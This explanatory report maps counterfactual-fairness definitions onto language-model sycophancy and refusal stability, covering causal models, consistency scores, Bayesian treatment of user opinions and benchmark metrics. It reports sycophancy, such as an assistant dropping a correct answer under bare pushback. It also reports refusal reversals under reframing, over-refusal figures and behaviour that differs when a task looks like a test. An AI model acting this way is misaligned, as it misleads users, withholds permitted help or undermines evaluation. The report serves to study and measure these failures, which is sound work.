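# Counterfactual invariance: applying fairness methods to sycophancy and refusal in language models

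## Counterfactual fairness and the two alignment properties

Counterfactual invariance is the property that a model's output stays the same when one chosen factor changes and everything that factor does not cause stays fixed. The idea comes from research on fairness in machine learning, where the model is typically a program that prices insurance or screens loan applicants, and the chosen factor is a protected attribute such as race or sex. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, can be held to the same requirement. An assistant is sycophantic if it praises an essay because the user says they like it. It lacks refusal stability if it refuses a request in one wording but grants the same request, with the same likely use, in another. Fairness researchers have definitions, tests and training methods for this kind of requirement, and how much of their work applies to language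 models depends on exactly what the definitions require.

### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

The definitions rest on the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The model has a set of background variables, written U, a set of observable variables, and one equation for each observable variable. Nothing else in the model causes the background variables, and they are usually unobserved. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and from U. Drawing an arrow from every cause to its effect gives a graph. In an example that *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) takes from Pearl, the season affects both the rain and how long a farmer runs the sprinkler, and the rain and sprinkler together determine how slippery the pavement is.

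An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant. For example, someone sets the sprinkler to run for ten minutes, whatever the season. This differs from observing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, because the observation also carries information about the season. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. You can learn the boiler pressure by reading the barometer, but if you break the barometer and force it to zero, the pressure doesn't change.

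A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. For example, after a worker falls on slippery pavement, we might ask whether it would have been slippery that day with the sprinkler off. The calculation has three steps. Abduction infers the background variables from the facts of that day. Action replaces the sprinkler's equation with "off". Prediction recomputes the slipperiness from the altered equations and the inferred background. The abduction step makes the answer specific to the conditions of that day, including any rain.

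Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this machinery into a criterion for decisions about people. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, and Ŷ the model's prediction. Write Ŷ(a′) for the prediction the person would have received had A been a′. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for all x and a, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′,

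P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides condition on the same facts, x and a, so both are about the same actual person. The criterion requires that person's prediction to have the same distribution in the real world and in a world where the person had belonged to another group. Changing the attribute also changes whatever it causes, so if race influences where people live, the counterfactual person may have a different address. The criterion is also stricter than a rule about averages. Kusner and colleagues point out that a system could discriminate against half of the individuals and in favor of the other half, and still show no average effect of the attribute.

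### The red car

In the paper's main example, a car insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive driving, U, makes accidents more likely and also makes people prefer red cars, X. Members of one racial group (race is A) like red cars more than others do, for reasons unrelated to their driving, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. In the linear version, X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

For example, suppose α = β = 1 and γ = 2, half of all drivers are in each group (A = 0 or 1), and X is a score for how red the car is. Let U be the number of heads in three coin tosses, independent of A. If the insurer deletes race from its records and fits a least-squares line to X alone, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, the fitted line is Ŷ = 1.5X. For a driver with A = 1 and X = 3, abduction gives U = 2. If this driver had belonged to the other group, U would still be 2, but X would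 also be 2. The insurer's prediction is therefore 4.5 in the real world and 3 in the counterfactual one, while the driver's true value of Y is 4 in both. Race still affects what the insurer charges because car color acts as a proxy for it.

If the insurer puts race back in and fits Y to both X and A, least squares gives Ŷ = 2X − 2A, which is 4 for the same driver in either world. The formula uses race only to subtract the effect of race on car color, which leaves 2U. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that A does not cause, directly or through other variables. Changing A leaves those variables, such as U, unchanged, so any function of them is unchanged too.

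Adding the attribute to the inputs doesn't always make predictions fair, however. In a second example, the city government predicts arrests from neighborhood, and heavily policed neighborhoods produce more arrests regardless of who lives there. Neighborhood (X) therefore has its own effect on arrests (Y), say Y = γU + θX. A regression on X and A then retains a term αθA, so the prediction changes with race. Judging whether this procedure is fair in a given case therefore requires the causal graph.

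Counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy somewhat. On survey data from 21,790 American law students, Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades with a typical error of 0.873 when they used every feature, 0.894 when they left out race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 with two counterfactually fair models. A more serious weakness is that someone has to supply the causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that its equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. Many sets of equations fit the same data, and nobody can observe how the same applicant would have fared with a different race.

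### Group criteria and the general form

Most other fairness criteria avoid this difficulty by comparing groups. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 60 in group 1 and 30 in group 2 who would repay a loan.

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups, for example 40 approvals out of 100 in each.

Equalized odds requires approval rates to be equal across groups, both among people who would repay and among people who would default. A lender satisfies it by approving 80 percent of future repayers and 10 percent of future defaulters in each group, which gives 48 + 4 = 52 approvals in group 1 and 24 + 7 = 31 in group 2.

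Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. If 20 people in group 1 and 10 people in group 2 receive a repayment score of 0.7, then 14 of the 20 and 7 of the 10 should repay.

The lender with 52 and 31 approvals violates demographic parity, and its approved applicants also repay at different rates, 92 percent in group 1 and 77 percent in group 2. The criteria usually conflict in this way when the groups' repayment rates differ. None of the three criteria refers to causes or to what would have happened to a particular applicant.

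The counterfactual criterion needs no people in it at all. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, let Z be any factor that should not influence a prediction, and X(z) the input one would have seen had Z been z, with all else fixed. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor, f, gives the same output whichever value Z takes:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

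Veitch and colleagues open with the example of a program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Its output should not change when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". When Z is a protected attribute, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, and Veitch and colleagues show that it implies demographic parity or equalized odds, depending on the causal structure. Z can also be a user's opinion.

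### Preference training, sycophancy and refusal

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a very large collection of writing. To turn it into a chat assistant, they usually train it on example conversations and then on preferences. People or other AI models pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these choices to score responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88 percent.

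Reward model training depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding a constant to every score under one prompt leaves the training objective unchanged. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, likewise standardizes scores within each prompt. So neither step compares a model's response to a prompt with its response to the same prompt plus an irrelevant cue. If raters prefer responses that agree with their own views, the reward model can learn to give agreement higher scores, and the assistant then learns to agree.

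*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which a user asked which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the assistant correctly named China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistant apologized, cited United Nations food statistics and changed its answer to India, although the user had offered no fact or argument. The paper uses "sycophancy" to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways. This section uses the term more narrowly, to mean a shift toward what the user believes or wants when the user has given no reason to shift.

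Their models, now obsolete, included Claude 1.3, which wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less sycophantic overall than its predecessors. The evidence comes from about 4,100 simulated investigations, which a second model scored for "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Sycophancy still appears in some real conversations. In a study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

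All of these 2026 figures come from a grader's verdict on how the assistant behaved in a conversation, with no matched conversation in which the user held another view, which limits what they can establish. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that praise may be deserved, and that training against praise as such may discourage deserved praise without making the model's judgments more independent. A similar effect may explain a result for Claude Sonnet 5, where Anthropic found sycophancy markedly improved but discouraging, moralizing "wet blanket" replies slightly more common, although the company does not link the two. *From Constitutions to Control* proposes generating a second response after removing the details that signal the user's stance, then comparing the two responses. It uses the same kind of comparison to detect demographic discrimination. *SWAY* (2026) goes further and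 defines sycophancy as counterfactual, so that calling an answer sycophantic means claiming the model would have answered differently had the user taken a different stance.

A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks. For example, an assistant might decline to speak in the voice of a violent extremist, then comply when the user asks again and calls it a historical exercise. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice such a persona after the request was framed as academic or historical. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the framing gives any accurate information about how the user will use the text.

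The usual refusal statistics do not show how common such reversals are, because they are averages over separate prompts. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without any standing instructions from a developer, the model avoided facilitating harm on 94.67 percent of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. In the company's consumer app, it avoided facilitating harm on 99.53 percent of harmful requests and refused 0.34 percent of benign ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 also reports that over-refusal is rare. The roughly 5 percent of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 failed on without developer instructions could be requests it always grants, or requests it grants in one wording and refuses in another. Anthropic does use matched prompts in one test, of political even-handedness, with 1,350 pairs that take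 opposing sides of an issue. Mythos 5.1 treated 98.3 percent of the pairs even-handedly, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5.

### The correspondence

With these pieces in place, the fairness vocabulary maps onto the two alignment properties roughly as follows.

| Counterfactual fairness | Sycophancy resistance | Refusal stability |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute (race, sex) | User's opinion or insistence | Wording or framing of the request |
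| Decision (premium, loan) | Answer | Decision to help or refuse |
| Held fixed: whatever the attribute does not cause | Held fixed: the question and the evidence | Held fixed: the underlying request and its likely use |
| Proxy: a red car | Proxy: "I wrote this poem" | Proxy: academic vocabulary |

The sycophancy column has direct support in the work on counterfactual grading. The refusal column is more of an extrapolation.

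The red car example also applies to the last row. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it, or just to have written it. Deleting every stated opinion from a prompt would still leave the claim of authorship, just as deleting race left the color of the car.

In one respect language models are the easier case. An insurer has to infer the counterfactual driver from an unprovable set of equations, whereas a tester can write both prompts and run the model on each. Demir and colleagues do this for race and gender, with pairs of prompts that share a template and all other content. What gets harder is deciding whether two outputs are the same. A premium is a number, but two paragraphs can give identical advice in different words. Demir and colleagues therefore compare behavior. They let H(Y) stand for the conclusions, recommendations,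 assumptions, supporting information and tone of a response Y, and require that each behavior h be about equally likely under the two prompts x and x′:

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′).

No general formula for H exists, so in training they fall back on a reward model's scores as a stand-in.

The correspondence is weakest in its first row. Kusner and colleagues take the protected attributes as given, and an insurer that accepts their causal graph has no reason to let race affect the premium. It is less clear that a model should ignore a user's opinion, because the opinion often comes with reasons. *SWAY* considers it rational for a model to revise its answer because of new evidence or a compelling argument, but counts a revision made because the user sounds certain as giving way to social pressure. If the user in the rice exchange had pasted in a production table with India at the top,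 changing the answer might have been right.

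## Stating the properties: what may vary and what must stay fixed

A definition of sycophancy resistance has to distinguish a user who only asks "Are you sure?" from one who pastes in a production table as evidence. Refusal stability is similarly hard to define because some changes in wording also change what a request is for. Stating either property formally requires choosing which factor varies, what counts as the "same output", how to construct the counterfactual, and through which causal paths the factor may affect the output.

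### The factor that varies

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in the factor under test, z. For language models, the pair is usually a clean prompt, which contains only the request, and a wrapped prompt, which adds a cue or framing to the same request.

For sycophancy, the usual z is a stated opinion, such as "I think it's India". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) lists other cues that invite agreement, including leading questions, emotionally framed claims, appeals to authority and pushback against an earlier reply. A model may resist one of these cues but not another, so a claim that it resists sycophancy is incomplete unless z is specified.

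Testing the effect of insistence requires a second turn, in which the tester objects to the model's first answer. Asking again might change the answer even without an objection, so a cleaner test compares two versions of that turn, one with an objection and one with a neutral request to repeat the answer.

Claimed identity is a property of the text. The model usually can't check a claim like "I'm a nurse", so comparing prompts with and without that sentence tests the effect of the claim, not of the user's actual profession.

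Wording is harder to handle than the other attributes because it has no natural pair of values to swap. "How do I get into a locked car?" and "How do I get into my locked car?" differ by one word, but that word is relevant to how the answer is likely to be used. Anyone testing refusal stability therefore has to decide first which rewordings count as the same request.

### What counts as the same output

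A language model samples its text, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. Equality therefore has to apply to probabilities.

The strictest version requires the two response distributions to be equal, so that P(Y = y | x) = P(Y = y | x′) for every possible text y. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) defines resistance to pressure this way. Taken literally, the condition is too strong. If a user mentions having written a poem, a good reply may say "your poem" where it would otherwise say "the poem", which isn't sycophancy. Mohsin and colleagues therefore judge sycophancy by a semantic distance between the responses and tolerate small differences.

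Equal meaning is a weaker requirement. It groups texts by what they assert or recommend, and each group must be equally probable under both prompts. The behavioral comparison by Demir and colleagues is an example. A person or another model has to sort the texts into these groups.

Equal decision is weaker still. It requires only that P(D = refuse | x) = P(D = refuse | x′), where D is the decision to help or refuse. This is easy to check, but a model that agrees to both versions of a request passes even if it answers one carefully and the other vaguely.

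Equal distributions over texts guarantee equal distributions over meanings. These in turn guarantee equal decision rates, as long as texts that help and texts that refuse are never grouped under the same meaning. Neither guarantee holds in reverse. For refusal stability, the natural level to compare is the decision to help or refuse, and for a factual question it is the answer given. Feedback on an essay needs a finer comparison than either, because the sycophancy may lie entirely in the amount of praise.

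### Input relations and output relations

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a general notation for such conditions. They argue that many failures of language models are invisible when each response receives its own separate grade, and they define consistency over groups of inputs and outputs. Let R(x₁, x₂) be a relation that two inputs may or may not stand in, and S(y₁, y₂) a relation between the two outputs. The consistency score is

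φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The score is −1 if the inputs stand in relation R and the outputs fail to stand in relation S. In every other case it is 0, so unrelated inputs never count against the model. The aim is to make the average of φ over the model's sampled outputs as high as possible.

For answer sycophancy, R holds when two prompts are semantically equivalent but differ in the preference the user reveals, and S holds when the two answers are semantically equivalent. Other choices of R and S give other properties. If R relates a prompt to its paraphrases, φ measures robustness to wording. If R relates two chat histories that contain the same question but suggest a different race or gender, φ measures bias.

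The score also penalizes randomness in the model's answers. Suppose a model gives answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent of the time, with or without the user's opinion. The opinion has no influence, but two independent samples agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so φ averages −0.32. Only a model that always gives the same answer reaches 0. Comparing the answer probabilities under the two prompts avoids this problem but requires many more samples.

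A useless model can also satisfy the constraint. If it answers every question with "I can't say", its answers never depend on the user's opinion, and if it refuses every request, it has perfect refusal stability. To avoid such degenerate solutions, Pres and colleagues recommend combining φ with an ordinary training objective that rewards helpful and specific responses, for instance by maximizing L(θ) + λE[φ], where L measures ordinary performance, θ stands for the model's parameters and λ sets the weight of consistency.

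Some changes to the input ought to change the output. Pres and colleagues distinguish invariance, f(g(x)) = f(x), from equivariance,

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)),

in which a change g to the input produces a matching change g′ in the output. Their example is a model that learns a new fact, that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. It should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. A model that repeated the new fact but left its other answers alone would be invariant where it should be equivariant.

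A model's decision to refuse should stay the same under some edits to a request and change under others. Pres and colleagues describe rules under which responses stay the same within a class of requests and change in a prescribed way between classes, and they give safety rules as one example. Rewording a harmless chemistry question should not affect whether the model answers, but changing it into a request for a nerve agent should make the model refuse. Researchers who work on text classifiers call the second kind of edited input an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that its correct output differs from the original's.

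The sycophancy constraint makes no such allowance. If two otherwise equivalent prompts reveal different user preferences, the answers must match, even if the user is usually right about the subject. Yet in an appendix on serving users with different values, the same paper calls for different answers to two users whose groups hold conflicting principles. The choice of R therefore determines whether a response should ignore what the user thinks or act on it.

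One objection is that this only moves the problem from writing good answers to writing good relations. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two responses are consistent is easier than producing consistent ones, and that language models can do the checking. This is persuasive for S, which compares two texts, but less so for R in the case of sycophancy. Whether an opinion carries information depends on who holds it and why, and the text may not reveal either.

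### Editing a prompt and changing a user

A tester who can run both prompts can skip abduction, the step in which the car insurer had to infer a driver's hidden background. The model's output depends on the text it receives and on the random numbers used in sampling, and the tester can average over the random numbers by running each prompt many times. The tester can therefore directly measure how this model responds to these two texts.

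The question about users is harder. If Z in Veitch and colleagues' definition is a user's opinion, then X(z) is the message that the user would have written with a different opinion, and editing the original message may not produce it. For example, a café owner writes, "I'm excited about opening a second café. What should I put in my pitch to the bank?" and a tester replaces "excited" with "worried". A worried owner might instead have asked whether to open the café.

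Fairness researchers know a version of this gap. Some experiments randomize the names on job applications to see how employers treat applicants of different races. Kusner and colleagues interpret these experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, the employer's perception of it, and not on everything that race affects in a person's life. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, build a criterion on the same idea. They separate the protected attribute from its proxies, such as a name, because it is hard even to say what an intervention on someone's race would be, while changing a name is straightforward. With R now standing for the prediction and P for the proxy, a predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination if

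P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′,

where do(P = p) means that someone sets the proxy to p by hand. A prompt edit is an intervention of this kind. It shows the influence of a sentence, which is only one of the signs of an opinion.

An edit can miss influence, because the rest of the café owner's message may still sound enthusiastic and the model may respond to that. It can also exaggerate influence, if the model responds to the oddness of a worried person asking for a sales pitch. A second language model could rewrite the whole message from the other point of view, but it would have to infer why this user might have been worried, which is abduction again. Comparing real users with different opinions doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Kusner and colleagues warn in the fairness case, two people who match on every observed feature but differ in the protected attribute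 generally also differ in their hidden background.

For alignment purposes, though, we often don't want the full counterfactual. If the owner had been worried and had asked whether to open the café, a different answer would have been correct because the question was different. The owner's opinion would have affected the answer by changing the question, which is acceptable. The tester excludes this effect from the measurement by keeping the question fixed.

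### Resolving variables and path-specific fairness

University admissions raise the same issue. In a case at Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Kilbertus and colleagues recount that women had applied to more competitive departments, and that after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Gender affected admission through the choice of department. If that effect is acceptable, counterfactual fairness is too strict, because it forbids every effect of gender on the decision.

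Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a resolving variable, a variable that the protected attribute influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If there are no resolving variables, every path from the attribute to the decision counts as discrimination. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the attribute may affect the prediction only through that outcome, which is a causal analogue of equalized odds.

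They also describe two starting points for deciding about paths nobody has discussed. A skeptic forbids every path unless a resolving variable justifies it, and a benevolent observer allows every path unless it passes through a suspect proxy. The sycophancy constraint of Pres and colleagues matches the skeptic's starting point, because it holds the question fixed and allows no other effect of the user's opinion.

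Labeling whole variables is sometimes too coarse. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, label paths instead. A decision is fair toward a person if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the condition as an equation. In simplified notation, with π for the set of unfair paths and O for the known facts about the person,

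P(Ŷ(a′ along π, a elsewhere) = y | O = o) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | O = o).

If π contains every path, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) also notes.

Suppose a university scores applicants by adding an interview rating to a department term, which is lower for competitive departments. Biased interviewers take two points off women's ratings, and gender also affects which department applicants choose, which lowers women's department term by one point. A woman with a rating of 5 and a department term of 3 scores 8. Chiappa and Gillam would set her gender to the male baseline only along the link to the interview rating, which would raise her rating to 7 and her score to 10. Full counterfactual fairness would also undo the department effect and give her 11.

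The correction keeps what the interview revealed about this particular applicant. Discarding the rating or replacing it with an average would also remove the bias, but would lose that information. Kilbertus and colleagues find a related problem in a linear example. A predictor without access to the protected attribute can't subtract the attribute's unacceptable effect on a feature. The obvious remedy is to ignore the feature, but that also removes acceptable influences. Deleting a user's opinion from the prompt likewise removes any information in the opinion along with the pressure.

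### Two graphs

In the graph for sycophancy, the user's opinion affects the answer along two paths, one through pressure and one through evidence. Pressure covers the user's insistence, displeasure and evident wish for agreement. Evidence covers any reasons or data the user supplies, as well as the fact that the user holds the opinion, because people often believe things partly because they are true. The question also has its own arrow to the answer.

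The path through pressure is a forbidden influence, a causal route by which a factor should not affect the output. The path through evidence is a permitted influence. Writing q for the question, e for the evidence and p for the pressure, a model should meet two conditions:

Invariance to pressure: f(q, e, p) = f(q, e, p′).

Responsiveness to evidence: f(q, e, p) ≠ f(q, e′, p) when e and e′ support different answers.

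Mohsin and colleagues state nearly the same pair of conditions, and count a model as sycophantic if it violates either. Their definition therefore excludes a stubborn model that ignores everything the user says, because such a model meets the first condition but fails the second. However, the second condition is weak. It only requires the outputs to differ, so a model that always moved away from the evidence would satisfy it.

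The two arrows out of the opinion are hard to separate because one sentence can act through both. Mohsin and colleagues count a user's pharmacological reasoning as evidence, and count "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure. This rule is workable for building test prompts, but if most people who write such a sentence are doctors, the sentence is also some evidence of what is true. No edit to the prompt can remove the sentence's pressure and keep its information, although some researchers try to block such influences by fixing the model's internal activations.

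The graph for refusal starts with the user's intent, which the model never observes. Intent affects what the user asks for and how they word it. The user's identity also affects the wording, since a chemist and a teenager will describe the same reaction differently, and it affects what the user is likely to do with the answer. The decision depends on the request, its wording and any claims about identity. Wording is allowed to affect the decision through the model's estimate of the likely use, but not directly, as when a model reacts to an alarming word.

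Whether a model refuses should depend on a request's likely use, but the model infers that use mostly from wording and claimed identity, which should not matter in themselves. If the decision had to be completely invariant to wording, the model could not use most of its information about intent. Refusal stability is narrower, requiring the same decision for two wordings only if the request and its likely use are the same.

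The likely use behind a phrase can change over time even when the wording stays the same. Suppose that 1 percent of the people who ask a certain question mean harm, and that the phrase "for my chemistry class" appears in 20 percent of the harmless requests and 2 percent of the harmful ones. The phrase then lowers the probability that the person asking means harm from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If people who mean harm learn that the phrase works and all of them add it, the phrase instead raises that probability from 1 percent to about 4.8 percent.

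### How much a user's opinion should count

The permitted route in the sycophancy graph can be worked out in numbers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model assigns A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A user who is right 90 percent of the time on such questions says, "I think it's B." If A is true, the user says this with probability 0.1, and if B is true, with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule gives

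P(A | user says B) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

The model should now favor B. If the user is right only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the model should not change its probabilities.

| How often the user is right | Probability of A after the user says B |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.80 |
| 70 percent | 0.63 |
| 80 percent | 0.50 |
| 90 percent | 0.31 |
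| 99 percent | 0.04 |

The user's sentence is the same in every row, so no rule based only on it can give the right answer in all of them. A model that must pick one answer should switch to B if the user's reliability is higher than its own 80 percent, and otherwise stay with A.

In these terms, responsiveness to evidence is an equivariance. Let g add the statement "I think it's B" from a user who is right with probability r. The matching change g′ multiplies the odds of A to B by (1 − r)/r. At r = 0.9, the odds go from 4:1 to 4:9. At r = 0.5, the multiplier is 1, so g′ changes nothing. Pres and colleagues' sycophancy constraint is therefore exactly right for users at chance, and increasingly wrong as users become more reliable.

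If the 90 percent user repeats "It's B, I'm sure" without having learned anything new, the probability of A should stay at 0.31, because the repetition, unlike the first statement, adds no evidence. A model that treated it as a second independent opinion would multiply the odds of A by 1/9 again, lowering the probability to about 0.05.

A user's claimed identity matters only to the extent that it distinguishes reliable users from others. Suppose half of all users are experts who are right 90 percent of the time and the other half are guessing. An unidentified user is then right 70 percent of the time, and if that user says B, the probability of A falls to 0.63. If 90 percent of the experts and 30 percent of the guessers call themselves experts, three quarters of those who make the claim are experts. People who claim to be experts are then right 80 percent of the time, and the probability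 of A falls to 0.50 when one of them says B. If guessers make the claim as often as experts do, it gives no information about reliability, and the probability of A is still 0.63.

These figures assume that the model's 0.8 is well calibrated and that the user's errors are independent of the model's. If both learned the answer from the same web page, the user's agreement or disagreement is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. The larger difficulty is that the model has to estimate r from a few lines of text. If users are right 60 percent of the time but the model assumes 90 percent, a user's disagreement will lower its confidence to 0.31 when the correct figure is 0.73. Ignoring the opinion and staying at 0.8 would have been much closer. This is a reasonable argument for treating bare opinions as pressure, as a rule of thumb, until a model can judge reliability well.

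### Who decides which routes are forbidden

Fairness researchers acknowledge that their definitions don't settle what may vary and what must stay fixed. Kilbertus and colleagues leave the choice of resolving variables to whoever applies the method, and Chiappa and Gillam start from a given division into fair and unfair paths. Data can't settle the question either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even once the resolving variables are chosen, statistics on the observed variables can't in general show whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, because two different causal graphs can produce identical data. Even when the graph is fully known, two people who label its paths differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

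The same judgment appears in definitions of sycophancy. Li and colleagues call a response sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the response shifts toward it, and the shift reduces "epistemic integrity", for example by dropping a needed correction or overstating certainty. A shift in response to new evidence may be appropriate. The first two conditions are close to a counterfactual test, but applying the third requires someone to judge what a good response would have been.

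In practice, model developers are the first to decide what may vary and what must stay fixed. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the revision, says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, application developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new subsection of the Spec describes how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. In this report's terms, that makes a user's history a permitted influence on how the model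 interprets a request.

Some of the Spec's rules are close to invariance conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes one that requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task shows signs of being a test. Here z is the appearance of a test, which must not affect how the model treats side effects, though an explicit instruction to treat them as unreal may.

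The Spec's guidance on sycophancy is harder to translate into a property. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and also against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn users who are making a mistake and then let them make it. If so, a user who says "No, do it my way" should be able to change what the model does but not what it reports as true, and a test has to specify which of these two outputs it measures.

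Mowshowitz notes that users can also explicitly override the principles that the Spec places at user level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" at that level in the February 2025 edition. A rule at user level lets someone ask for encouragement without criticism and get it, so an explicit request may influence the tone and content of feedback, but a hint that the user would like praise may not.

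OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) defends this division of authority by arguing that the company would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI still makes many smaller moral judgments whenever it sets a boundary, and public benefit is not its only consideration. Its *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A refusal that depends on a user's claimed profession may therefore reflect a view about likely use or about liability, and a counterfactual pair will show the same difference in either case.

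## Measuring sycophancy: pressure and evidence

Once a tester has decided that a user's bare opinion should not affect an answer, the simplest measurement is to ask each question twice, once as a clean prompt and once as a wrapped prompt that includes the opinion. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the answer changes. A low flip rate may mean that the model resists sycophancy, but it may also mean that the model is stubborn or just very confident.

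### Flip rates and baselines

The tester must first choose which answer the user suggests. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) records the model's answer to the clean prompt, then suggests an option that is neither that answer nor the correct one. The sycophancy rate is the share of wrapped prompts on which the model picks the suggested option. The paper always takes the model's most probable output, so every match is a real change of answer.

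If the tester samples answers instead, the model will sometimes pick the suggested option by chance. The fix is to subtract the clean rate:

P(nudged answer | cue) − P(nudged answer | no cue).

For example, a model might name India as the largest rice producer on 10 percent of clean runs and on 35 percent of runs in which the user says "I think it's India", so the opinion raises the rate by 25 percentage points.

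An older version compares accuracy instead. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) writes it as expected accuracy without a suggestion minus expected accuracy with one, where the suggestion is typically a randomly drawn option. This version depends heavily on how accurate the model is without a suggestion. On four-option questions, a model that always adopts a random suggestion is right 25 percent of the time. If it scores 85 percent without a suggestion, the measure is 60 points, but if the questions are so hard that it scores 25 percent, the measure is zero, although the model is just as sycophantic.

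Some benchmarks separate answer changes by direction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses SycEval, which classifies changes from right to wrong as "regressive" and changes from wrong to right as "progressive". The paper focuses on the regressive rate because a progressive change is not clearly an error. That is reasonable for counting errors, but a model that never changes its answer, even when it is wrong, gets a perfect regressive rate.

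### Opposite nudges

*SWAY* compares two wrapped prompts that push in opposite directions. If A is one of two possible answers, the score is

S = log₁₀ [ (P(A | nudge toward A) + τ) / (P(A | nudge away from A) + τ) ].

Each P is the share of prompts in a dataset on which the model chooses A, and τ is a constant, 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. In one dataset, the model chooses the better of two responses to a question, and the prompt adds either "It's certainly A" or "It's certainly not A". If the model chooses A on 80 percent of prompts after the first sentence and 40 percent after the second, S = log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30. A score of zero means the direction of the nudge made no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to go against the user. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, so the score also works for moral and political questions.

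The researchers tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three datasets. On moral disputes from Reddit, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, meaning it was about 3.3 times as likely to condemn the poster when nudged that way as when nudged the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, a factor of about 1.3. Confident wording generally had more effect than tentative wording, and commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the most effect.

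Because the score is a ratio, its largest values need careful interpretation. Mistral scored 5.97 on the response comparisons when the nudge was a confident command. With 500 prompts, the score would have been below 2.7 if the model had chosen A even once after the opposite nudge, so it must never have done so. Most of the 5.97 therefore comes from the choice of τ, and setting τ to 0.001 would have given about 2.97. This condition, one of twelve, accounts for more than a third of Mistral's average of 1.35 on that dataset.

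Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged a nearly ideal −0.06 on debate questions, but it scored 0.32 when the user asked "Might it be the case?" and −0.97 when they asked "Isn't it certainly the case?" Contradicting users because they sound certain violates invariance as much as agreeing with them for the same reason.

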